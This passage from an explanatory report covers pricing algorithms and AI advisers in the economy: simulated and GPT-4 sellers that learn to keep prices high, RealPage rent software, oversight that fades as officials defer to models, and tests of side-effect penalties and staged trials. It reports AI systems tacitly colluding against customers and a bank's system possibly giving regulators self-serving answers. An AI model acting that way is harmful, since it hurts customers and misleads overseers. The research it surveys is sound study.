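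Economists also disagree about why the simulated prices are high. A seller may try a low price in a round when its rival's price is also low. It earns little, so it records a low estimate of the profit from that price. If it rarely tries that price again, it may keep charging a high one even though a cut would now be more profitable. In this case, prices are high because of a mistake in learning, not because sellers punish each other's price cuts.

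Several results support this explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes work in which short-sighted programs also calculated what each untried price would have earned, and their prices fell to the competitive level. It also describes high prices among programs that could not punish a rival. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can keep prices high with punishment under some conditions and without it under others. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a much broader range of algorithms. Calvano and colleagues have since defended their original result as genuine collusion, arguing that the programs respond to price cuts and that prices depend on how much weight the programs give to future profits.

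Customers pay the same whether high prices come from a learning mistake or from learned punishment strategies, but the remedies differ. Making a program explore more thoroughly would correct a learning mistake, but it might also help the program learn punishment strategies. A regulator that tested pricing software only for retaliation would miss high prices that arise without it.

Language models weaken the objection about training time, because a seller can use one without first training it on the market. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's, using a record of past prices and profits. Within 300 rounds, the models were charging well above the competitive price. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but small changes in wording affected how high prices went.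 GPT-4 is an old model by late-2026 standards, so the exact prices matter less than the sensitivity to wording. A shopkeeper who writes such an instruction would have little reason to expect it to affect competition.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public list showed which stations used it. The researchers inferred this from the price changes that stations must report to the competition authority. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of the shifts they found came around the time the software spread, which supports their method.

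Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt software when its local market is already changing. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A national chain's decision is unlikely to depend on local conditions around any one station, so it works like a natural experiment.

Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, only where stations had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, but they rose when both did. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that rise at 28%, or about 2 cents a litre on a margin of 8 cents. Their 2024 article supersedes this estimate, so the 28% figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

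This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasts alone, because those should also have helped stations without competitors and a single adopter in a two-station market. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

The evidence that margins rose is strong, because the prices come from official reports. The evidence that software caused the rise is fairly good, but it assumes that the adopters were identified correctly and that headquarters did not make another change at the same time that raised margins only where there was competition. The study cannot establish whether managers wanted or expected the higher margins. It inferred the use of software from prices, so it could not examine the code or the managers' instructions to the software.

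### Rent recommendations in the United States

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the managers of apartment buildings. Its main product was originally called YieldStar. In 2017 RealPage bought a competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). By 2023, these products covered about 4.2 million homes, roughly a tenth of all rented homes in US metropolitan areas.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes how YieldStar worked. YieldStar used a building's own data and market data to forecast supply and demand and to estimate the price elasticity of demand, which measures how many tenants a building loses when it raises the rent. It then recommended a rent for each type of flat, which a manager could accept or review. Managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of recommendations.

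A great deal depends on which elasticity the software uses. If one building raises its rent, its tenants can move next door. If all the nearby buildings that use the software raise their rents together, fewer tenants have somewhere cheaper to go, so demand is less elastic. In a simple textbook model, the most profitable rent is

rent = cost / (1 − 1/*e*)

where *e* is the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate an elasticity of 3.26 for a typical building. With a monthly cost of $1,000 per flat, the formula gives a rent of $1,442. If the relevant figure for a group of buildings were 3.1, the rent would be $1,476. A small difference in one estimated number, which no tenant or manager would see, adds $34 a month.

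RealPage has not published its full method, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer from rents and occupancy whether landlords were coordinating. They searched surveys, press releases and social media for management companies that used the software, and matched those companies to annual data on more than 37,000 buildings from 2005 to 2019.

Among buildings of similar quality in the same city, landlords who used pricing software charged lower rents and filled more of their flats than non-users during the recession of 2008–2010. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats than non-users. Coordination would not lower rents in a recession, so the software seems to have helped landlords respond faster to changes in demand.

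In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same pricing software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Faster responses to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggests coordination. Higher costs could also explain it.

Their last test tries to separate the effect of costs on rents from the effect of coordination. They used tenants' choices in ten cities to estimate how many would leave each building if its rent rose. From these estimates, they calculated the profit margin landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit, and the margin they would choose if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each margin from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. Under the correct assumption about landlords' behaviour, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to the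 number of similar buildings nearby, because close competitors affect a landlord's margin but should not affect its cost of running the building.

For 2009–2017, a model in which users of the same product maximized joint profit fitted the data better than a model of competition. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant. There was no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other. For 2018–2019, after the merger, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all users from competition.

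Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each home priced with the software. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million homes is about $1.3 billion. In a presentation to the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, they instead estimated $53 a month, assuming that the two merged products coordinate fully. The test on post-merger data does not establish full coordination.

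*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a larger estimate. It isolates the effect of coordination and puts it at $70 a month per home and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. It does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's findings, because the Council took its elasticities from an earlier version of their work. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose argument appears in a PYMNTS article, give a reason to expect a smaller effect. Apartment buildings are usually nearly full, so if one landlord raises its rent, the others have few empty flats to offer its tenants. Landlords therefore have less to gain from coordinating.

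### RealPage's reply and the question of intent

RealPage says its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It also says it used combined, anonymised data to estimate elasticity, and that landlords were free to change or ignore its recommendations. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlord association AAMD, adds that the programs recommend lower rents when flats stay empty. The lower rents during the recession support that claim, but they do not rule out coordination, since software could respond to demand and still keep rents above the competitive level.

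Even if the software did raise rents above that level, it could have done so without anyone planning it. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possible causes. The software might learn to coordinate, as in Calvano's simulations, someone might have programmed it to maximise joint profit, or it might contain a statistical error. Rents tend to rise when many people want to move in, so a simple regression can make tenants seem less sensitive to rent than they are. This is the same kind of confounding that produced the price puzzle, and it would lead the software to recommend rents that are too high.

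The software company's incentives do not settle the question either. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that a supplier should recommend competitive prices, because landlords would be less willing to buy software that recommended higher ones. But landlords who already use the software may be more likely to keep it if coordinated rents raise their income.

Calder-Wang and Kim state that their results are not forensic evidence of collusion and cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. The rise in rents as the software spread is well documented. Coordination could plausibly have caused part of the rise, but that inference depends on their model of tenants and costs. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are still trying to separate the effect of pooling information from that of collusion. Investigators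 would need the code, internal messages and testimony to find out whether anyone intended the increase.

### The government's case and the laws that followed

Tenants began suing RealPage in October 2022. The US Department of Justice filed its own suit in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, it also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. If true, these allegations would suggest that higher rents were intended rather than unforeseen.

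No court decided whether the Justice Department's allegations against RealPage were true. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company agreed to settle in November 2025, without a financial penalty or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the settlement, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage must also stop training its models on data from active leases and must remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases. A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

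A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice and states in May 2026, according to *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026). The judge had approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, on 1 July. Some state cases continued after the RealPage settlement.

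The settlement's effect is uncertain. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before. The settlement's main restrictions concern confidential data, but Calvano's simulated sellers needed only each other's public prices to collude, so removing the shared data would not prevent this.

Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that gathers and analyses data from several landlords and recommends prices. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. California changed its competition law to cover the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and to forbid anyone from coercing a business into adopting an algorithm's recommended price. California's first provision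 still requires evidence of an agreement, and neither state's law clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high by responding to each other's prices.

### Zillow's losses from buying homes

Pricing models can also harm the firm that uses them. In 2018, the property website Zillow began buying, repairing and reselling homes with the help of algorithmic price forecasts. It announced in November 2021 that it would close the home-buying business. Its third-quarter report recorded a write-down of about $304 million because Zillow had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told shareholders that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

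Forecasts that were accurate on average would not have been enough to prevent such losses. Suppose the company offers $300,000 each for many homes, half worth $290,000 and half worth $310,000. If owners know what their homes are worth, only those with the less valuable homes accept, and the company overpays by $10,000 on every home it buys. The owners' decisions select the homes the company overvalued, much as an optimiser selects the policy whose forecast errs most in its favour.

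Zillow's filings document the loss and attribute it to forecasts of resale prices. They do not show how much came from this kind of selection, from a change in the housing market or from managers' decisions about how quickly to buy. The company had already paused new purchases in October because of a shortage of workers to renovate homes. The loss was plainly unwanted, so intent is not in doubt as it is with RealPage.

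Zillow also had a strong reason to look for the mistake, because the losses appeared in its own accounts. When software raises rents above the competitive level, tenants pay the difference, and the landlord's accounts show higher income.

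## Tests of ways to detect or limit side effects before acting

Zillow had already bought the homes when it learned that its forecasts were too high. Finding a side effect earlier helps only if the operator can still reject the recommendation, and some economists doubt that operators will keep that ability.

### When an adviser becomes the decision-maker

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that financial authorities cannot count on keeping AI in an advisory role. In the June 2024 revision, they begin by arguing that officials come to trust the advice, checking it carefully at first but less once it has been right many times on routine tasks. Managers who see good results at low cost then assign the system harder tasks.

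Eventually, the authority depends on a model of the financial system that its own staff cannot understand. If staff use the model to compare responses to a crisis, they may see one option that looks sensible and others that look disastrous, and have no independent way to check the comparison or find a better option. The authority still signs the decision, but it has no real alternative to the advice. Switching the model off may also be too risky by then, because other vital work relies on it.

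Trust in a model also comes from routine tasks, which are a poor guide to how it will handle rare ones. Routine financial supervision produces plenty of data, but a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, call this wrong-way risk, because the model is least reliable for the most important decisions. Similarly, a city council that has followed ten good recommendations about bus fares has learned little about whether to trust one about an untried fuel tax.

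Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for judging a use of AI. The table shows how they apply these criteria to an easy task and a hard one.

| Criterion | Question | Routine forecasting | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or unavailable |
| Mutability | Do the rules change with events? | Very little | Fully |
| Objectives | Are they clear? | Mostly | Complex and conflicting |
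| Authority | Who can decide? | One body | Many bodies in several countries |
| Responsibility | Is it clear who is responsible? | Yes | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad are mistakes? | Moderate | Very severe |

These criteria help an authority decide where to use AI, but they do not directly test for side effects. The council's objective of shorter commutes is clear, but it omits what home-care workers pay for fuel.

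Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not solve the problem in a fast crisis. In a game-theoretic paper revised in July 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In a 2025 policy brief, they suggest that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, and they recommend emergency lending that starts automatically when markets reach set thresholds. The argument from trust still applies to a tax or an interest-rate decision, but this argument from speed does not, because officials can review such decisions for days or months.

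### How far people follow algorithmic advice

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Nave explained in a 2026 interview with Wharton Executive Education that a person who uses a calculator for one task stays in charge of the reasoning, while someone who surrenders adopts the AI's decision without noticing that they have handed it over.

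In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot gave correct or faulty answers. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of questions right without the chatbot, 71% when it gave correct answers, and 31% when it gave faulty ones.

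On these figures, correct advice raises accuracy by about 25 points and faulty advice lowers it by about 15, so access to the chatbot helps overall if its advice is right more than about 38% of the time. Following the advice can therefore be sensible on average but still leave people badly exposed to a rare, serious mistake.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how often people accept advice that contradicts their initial decision. As an alternative to AI advice, it proposes collecting human and AI judgments independently and then combining them. An operator could borrow part of this method by asking officials to write down the side effects they expect before they see the model's recommendation.

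People do not always follow advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received a recommendation and chose again. Those who started one unit further from the recommendation than others finished 0.925 units further from it, which suggests the advice moved most people very little. Adding a rationale made no statistically distinguishable difference.

Scepticism is useful only if people can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice that was right in 75% of trials. People followed 68% of the correct advice in the first version and 77% in the fourth, but they also followed more of the incorrect advice, up from 56% to 64%. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice much more than how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

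These experiments involve individuals and small stakes, not committees that set taxes. Evidence from real operators is also mixed. The Swiss placement officers accepted nearly every recommendation, including the random ones, so their agreement is little evidence that a recommendation was good. But Yellen could compare optimal-control paths with simple rules, and she did not defer to the optimal-control paths. Danielsson and Uthemann's outcome is therefore plausible but not inevitable, and more likely where officials have no independent way to judge a recommendation.

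### Policies that people can read

One way to help officials judge a recommendation is to let the optimiser choose only among simple policies. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, tried this with the AI Economist's training method. They simulated the Covid-19 pandemic in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state chose one of ten levels of restrictions, and the federal government chose a daily payment of up to $55 per person. Each state's rule had this form:

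chance of level *j* = exp(Σₖ *o*ₖ*W*ₖⱼ + *b*ⱼ) / *Z*

Here *o*ₖ is an input such as the number of people infected, *W*ₖⱼ is the weight that links this input to level *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the state's own leaning towards that level. Dividing by *Z* makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. Economists call this rule log-linear because the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum of the inputs, apart from the shared term *Z*.

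As a simplified example with two levels, suppose strict restrictions have a score of −1 plus twice the percentage of people infected, and loose ones have a score of zero. With 0.5% infected, the strict score is also zero and the chance of strict restrictions is 50%. With 1.5% infected, the strict score is 2 and the chance is 88%.

Anyone can inspect the rules' weights, which showed that the rules tightened restrictions as infections rose and loosened them as more people recovered or got vaccinated. The rules also had a strong and less sensible tendency to loosen restrictions simply because time had passed. If a new wave arrived late, this tendency would push towards looser restrictions while the infection weights pushed the other way. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could reduce or remove the rule's reliance on the date. Such a fault would be much harder to find in a large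 neural network.

The researchers had to run the simulation to find out what the restrictions would do to people, because the weights do not show this. In the simulation, fewer people died than under the policies governments actually used, but average unemployment was higher. Federal payments fell from $630 billion to $35 billion. The federal government's measure of welfare, a weighted mix of health and economic results, rose by 4.7%, but welfare improved in only 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. When the researchers trained new rules with a much higher federal priority on health, payments rose to $4.4 trillion on average.

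The accuracy of those predictions depends on the simulation, which captured 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in early 2021, a period the researchers had not used to fit it. The simulation assumed that infections never crossed state borders, that people never tired of restrictions, and that unemployment affected everyone in the same way. Even a reader who understood every weight therefore could not learn from them that, for example, restaurant workers would lose more than office workers.

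Trott and colleagues also varied how strongly restrictions affected infections and unemployment in the simulation. The learned rules still beat the historical policies in most cases, but not under certain combinations of large changes to both effects. This tests for errors in the model's numbers but not for effects the model omits. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and did not endorse using the rules for actual policy.

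A readable policy mainly helps people notice side effects they would otherwise miss, though it can also expose a misprediction when the rule relies on an implausible input. But even a one-line policy can have consequences that nobody can read from it. For example, the loss to home-care workers from a 40-cent fuel tax depends on facts about their work that the policy doesn't mention. Simplicity can also have a separate benefit. The two-coefficient interest-rate rules coped better than the optimal policy when people had to learn.

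### Penalties on side effects

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the optimiser's objective for any change to the world that its task does not require, so nobody has to list every possible harm. This is a softer version of holding fixed the attributes left out of the objective, since it discourages changes to them without forbidding them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, base the penalty on how much an action reduces the ability to reach other states of the world. If *x* is the actual state and *x*′ is the baseline, meaning the state that would hold without the action, the penalty is

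(1/*N*) Σₛ max(0, *R*(*x*′, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*))

where *N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily state *s* can be reached from *x*. It equals 1 if the world is already in *s*, shrinks by a fixed factor for every step needed, and is zero if *s* is out of reach.

Suppose a city's tram line can be running, suspended or torn up. Each change takes one step, and each step multiplies *R* by 0.9. A torn-up line can never return. With a running line as the baseline, suspending it reduces *R* for "running" from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3 = 0.03. Tearing it up reduces *R* for "running" from 1 to 0 and for "suspended" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3 = 0.63. The optimiser would need a much larger gain in its objective to justify the permanent change.

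Attainable utility preservation asks instead how an action changes the ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The optimiser maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each *Q*ᵢ is the most that the system could later achieve on some auxiliary goal *i*. If doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each of two goals, and selling the bus depot leaves 2 and 13, the penalty is λ × (8 + 3)/20 = 0.55λ. The gain of 3 counts against the sale as well as the loss of 8, which discourages the system from acquiring more power than it needs.

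Researchers tested both methods in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares. In one of these worlds, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, and a well-designed penalty makes the agent take a longer route. Attainable utility preservation produced this caution even when the auxiliary goals were random. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in a larger video game, based on Conway's Game of Life, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

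The grid worlds also showed that a side-effect penalty can create bad incentives if it measures change from the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used a conveyor belt that carries a dish to a diner. A penalty for differences from the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish away so that nobody eats it. In another test, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt. A penalty for differences from a world where the agent never acted gives it a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back so that it breaks. The agent avoided both problems when the penalty used relative reachability and compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

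The choice of baseline is harder in an economy because several policies could count as doing nothing, and a penalty on side effects doesn't determine which one to use. Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 3% and inflation rises from 2% to 5%. Leaving the rate alone lowers the real interest rate from 1% to −2%, which stimulates borrowing. Keeping the real rate at 1% would require a rate of 6%. Raising the rate to 4% therefore tightens policy by one percentage point relative to the first baseline but loosens it by two relative to the second. Economists could also defend a third baseline, the bank's usual response to inflation.

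Side-effect penalties are also difficult to use because nearly every economic intervention changes nearly every variable. For example, one plan might change 200 variables by 0.1 units each, while another lowers only the incomes of disabled people, by 15 units. A penalty that adds up absolute changes penalizes the first plan by 20 and the second by 15, so it favours the plan that concentrates all its harm on one group. Giving incomes a larger weight would correct this, but it requires knowing beforehand which variables matter, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A penalty strong enough to block all harmful changes might also block every useful policy.

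A penalty on side effects may also discourage welcome ones. If the penalty measures change from what would have happened had the planner never acted, as in the vase test, a planner that cut traffic with a fuel tax could lower its penalty by making the air dirty again.

A penalty can protect something the objective omits, but only if the model includes that thing or something closely tied to it. The penalty cannot correct a wrong prediction, because the optimiser uses the same model to calculate the penalty. If the model predicts that a subsidy will leave rents unchanged, the penalty for raising rents is zero.

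### Comparing independently built models

Comparing a model's predictions with those of a second model can reveal some of these mispredictions. For example, the two models that Mi and colleagues compared gave different predictions about government borrowing. A second model may also include a variable that the first lacks, and so reveal an effect that the first omits.

Checking an intervention with several models gives more protection if the models fail for different reasons. If each of five models has a 20% chance of missing a harmful effect, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If half of each model's risk instead comes from an error they all share, such as a missing variable, that chance rises to just over 10%, and adding more models with the same fault would not bring it below 10%.

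Economic models can share errors. Two teams may fit their equations to the same interest-rate records, so the same confounding can bias both models. They may also rely on the same theory. For example, most of the models in Hinterlang and Taenzer's test probably assume that people understand the policy.

Danielsson and Uthemann worry that banks and their supervisors will probably buy AI systems from the same few companies, because the most capable systems are so expensive to build. If a bank then does something harmful on its system's advice, a supervisor using the same system may see nothing wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different systems from the firms they regulate and consult several suppliers on important questions. They concede that conflicting analyses would then be a new problem.

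When models' forecasts conflict, an operator could choose the policy whose worst forecast is least bad, or postpone the decision until a trial can settle the disagreement. If only one model includes the relevant effect, a majority vote would discard its warning. Advice from several systems may also pressure the person who receives it to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from a panel of AIs in 50 prediction tasks, and treated pressure to conform as something to measure alongside accuracy.

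The 2025 policy brief also suggests that an authority's system could query banks' own AI systems about how they would respond to a proposed rule or a market shock, without collecting the banks' confidential data. The answers could reveal, for example, that many banks would sell the same assets at once. This addresses part of the Lucas critique, because the authority would learn about reactions to the new policy instead of assuming that banks would react as they did under the old one. The method is still a proposal, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that private systems optimise against the rules they face. A bank might therefore have its system give answers that encourage a lenient rule.

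### Testing a recommendation on a small scale

If models disagree or may share an error, the operator can first try the recommendation on part of the system. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is worthwhile. In the paper, an operator runs many similar units, such as shops, and has a simulator fitted to past data. Conditions may have changed since then in a way the operator cannot observe directly.

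Routine records may not reveal the change. If a shop orders 50 sandwiches and sells out every day, its sales look the same whether customers want 51 or 200. Refitting the simulator to those sales does not help, because they don't show how many more sandwiches the shop could have sold.

Parikh and colleagues show that the loss from such a hidden change can grow with the square of time. In their example, the benefit of the untried action grows by *D* in every period in which the operator keeps to its old action. From the moment the untried action becomes equally good, over the remaining *L* periods, the operator loses at least

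*D*(*L*/2)² − *D*/4

compared with the best fixed plan. With *D* = €1, the loss is about €2,500 over 100 periods and €10,000 over 200. Refitting the simulator more often makes no difference.

But if the simulator is still correct, no strategy, even one that learns from new data, has a higher expected total reward than the simulator's best policy, according to Parikh and colleagues' first theorem. Testing a worse action then only lowers the expected reward. The same is true when the simulator is out of date but routine data already identify the best action. A test can add value when routine data don't identify the best action, or when conditions keep changing and the refitted simulator lags behind.

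The operator does not know beforehand whether a hidden change has occurred, and finding out costs money. Suppose trying the alternative even once costs at least €1,000 if nothing has changed. To detect a change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator must accept an expected loss of at least (0.80 − 0.05) × €1,000 = €750 when nothing has changed. If the budget is €100 for each of four reviews, or €400 in total, a test with the same false-alarm rate can detect the change at most 5% + 400/1,000 = 45% of the time.

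The recommended method fixes the test's units, dates and random assignment of actions in advance, and leaves all other units on the current policy. The operator uses the simulator to estimate the test's expected loss and runs the test only if that estimate fits the budget. The simulator may also be wrong about this loss, so the real expected loss can exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors.

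Parikh and colleagues tested the method on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When ordering mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive and demand rose at most machines but the rise didn't appear in the sales data, planned experiments raised value by a median of 72% over the original policy, compared with 51% for refitting to routine sales and 50% for Thompson sampling, which keeps trying actions on all machines based on random draws from plausible models.

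Limited tests had the clearest advantage when demand had not changed. They lost about 2% of value in most cases, while Thompson sampling lost 87–96%. When demand changed slowly, however, Thompson sampling outperformed the other methods. Choosing tests at random from the simulator's list worked about as well as choosing those it ranked highest, so the simulator was mainly useful for deciding whether to test and estimating the cost.

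One of the method's central assumptions, that what happens to one unit does not affect the others, does not hold in an economy. A trial of the city's €40,000 housing subsidy on a few streets might not reveal the rise in rents, because such a small trial would leave plenty of builders available. The council would need to vary the subsidy across whole construction markets, as in two-level randomisation, which a central bank cannot do with an interest rate.

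The theorems also cover only the stated reward, which is profit for the vending machines. When the simulator is correct, its choice is best for profit but may be bad for something else. A staged test can catch mispredicted effects, and it can also catch effects that the objective omits if the operator records them. For example, the council could ask home-care workers about their fuel bills during a trial of the tax, even though its objective includes only minutes.

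### Where researchers have tested each remedy

| Remedy | Effects it can catch | Most realistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readable policy | Unnoticed effects and some mispredicted ones | A simulation fitted to US pandemic data |
| Side-effect penalty | Effects missing from the objective but present in the model | Grid worlds and a video game |
| Several models | Mispredicted effects, and omitted ones that another model includes | Models estimated from data on real economies |
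| Staged test | Mispredicted effects, and omitted ones that the operator measures | Trials of real job programmes; simulated vending machines for the budgeted version |

Comparing models and running staged trials have the strongest evidence from economic systems, although most of the job trials tested programmes designed by people, not recommendations from an optimiser. Side-effect penalties have the weakest evidence, because they were tested in grid worlds and a game that have no prices, wages or competition. An operator could add pessimistic scoring to any of the four. None of these tests gave officials a recommendation with a known side effect and measured whether the method helped them find it.
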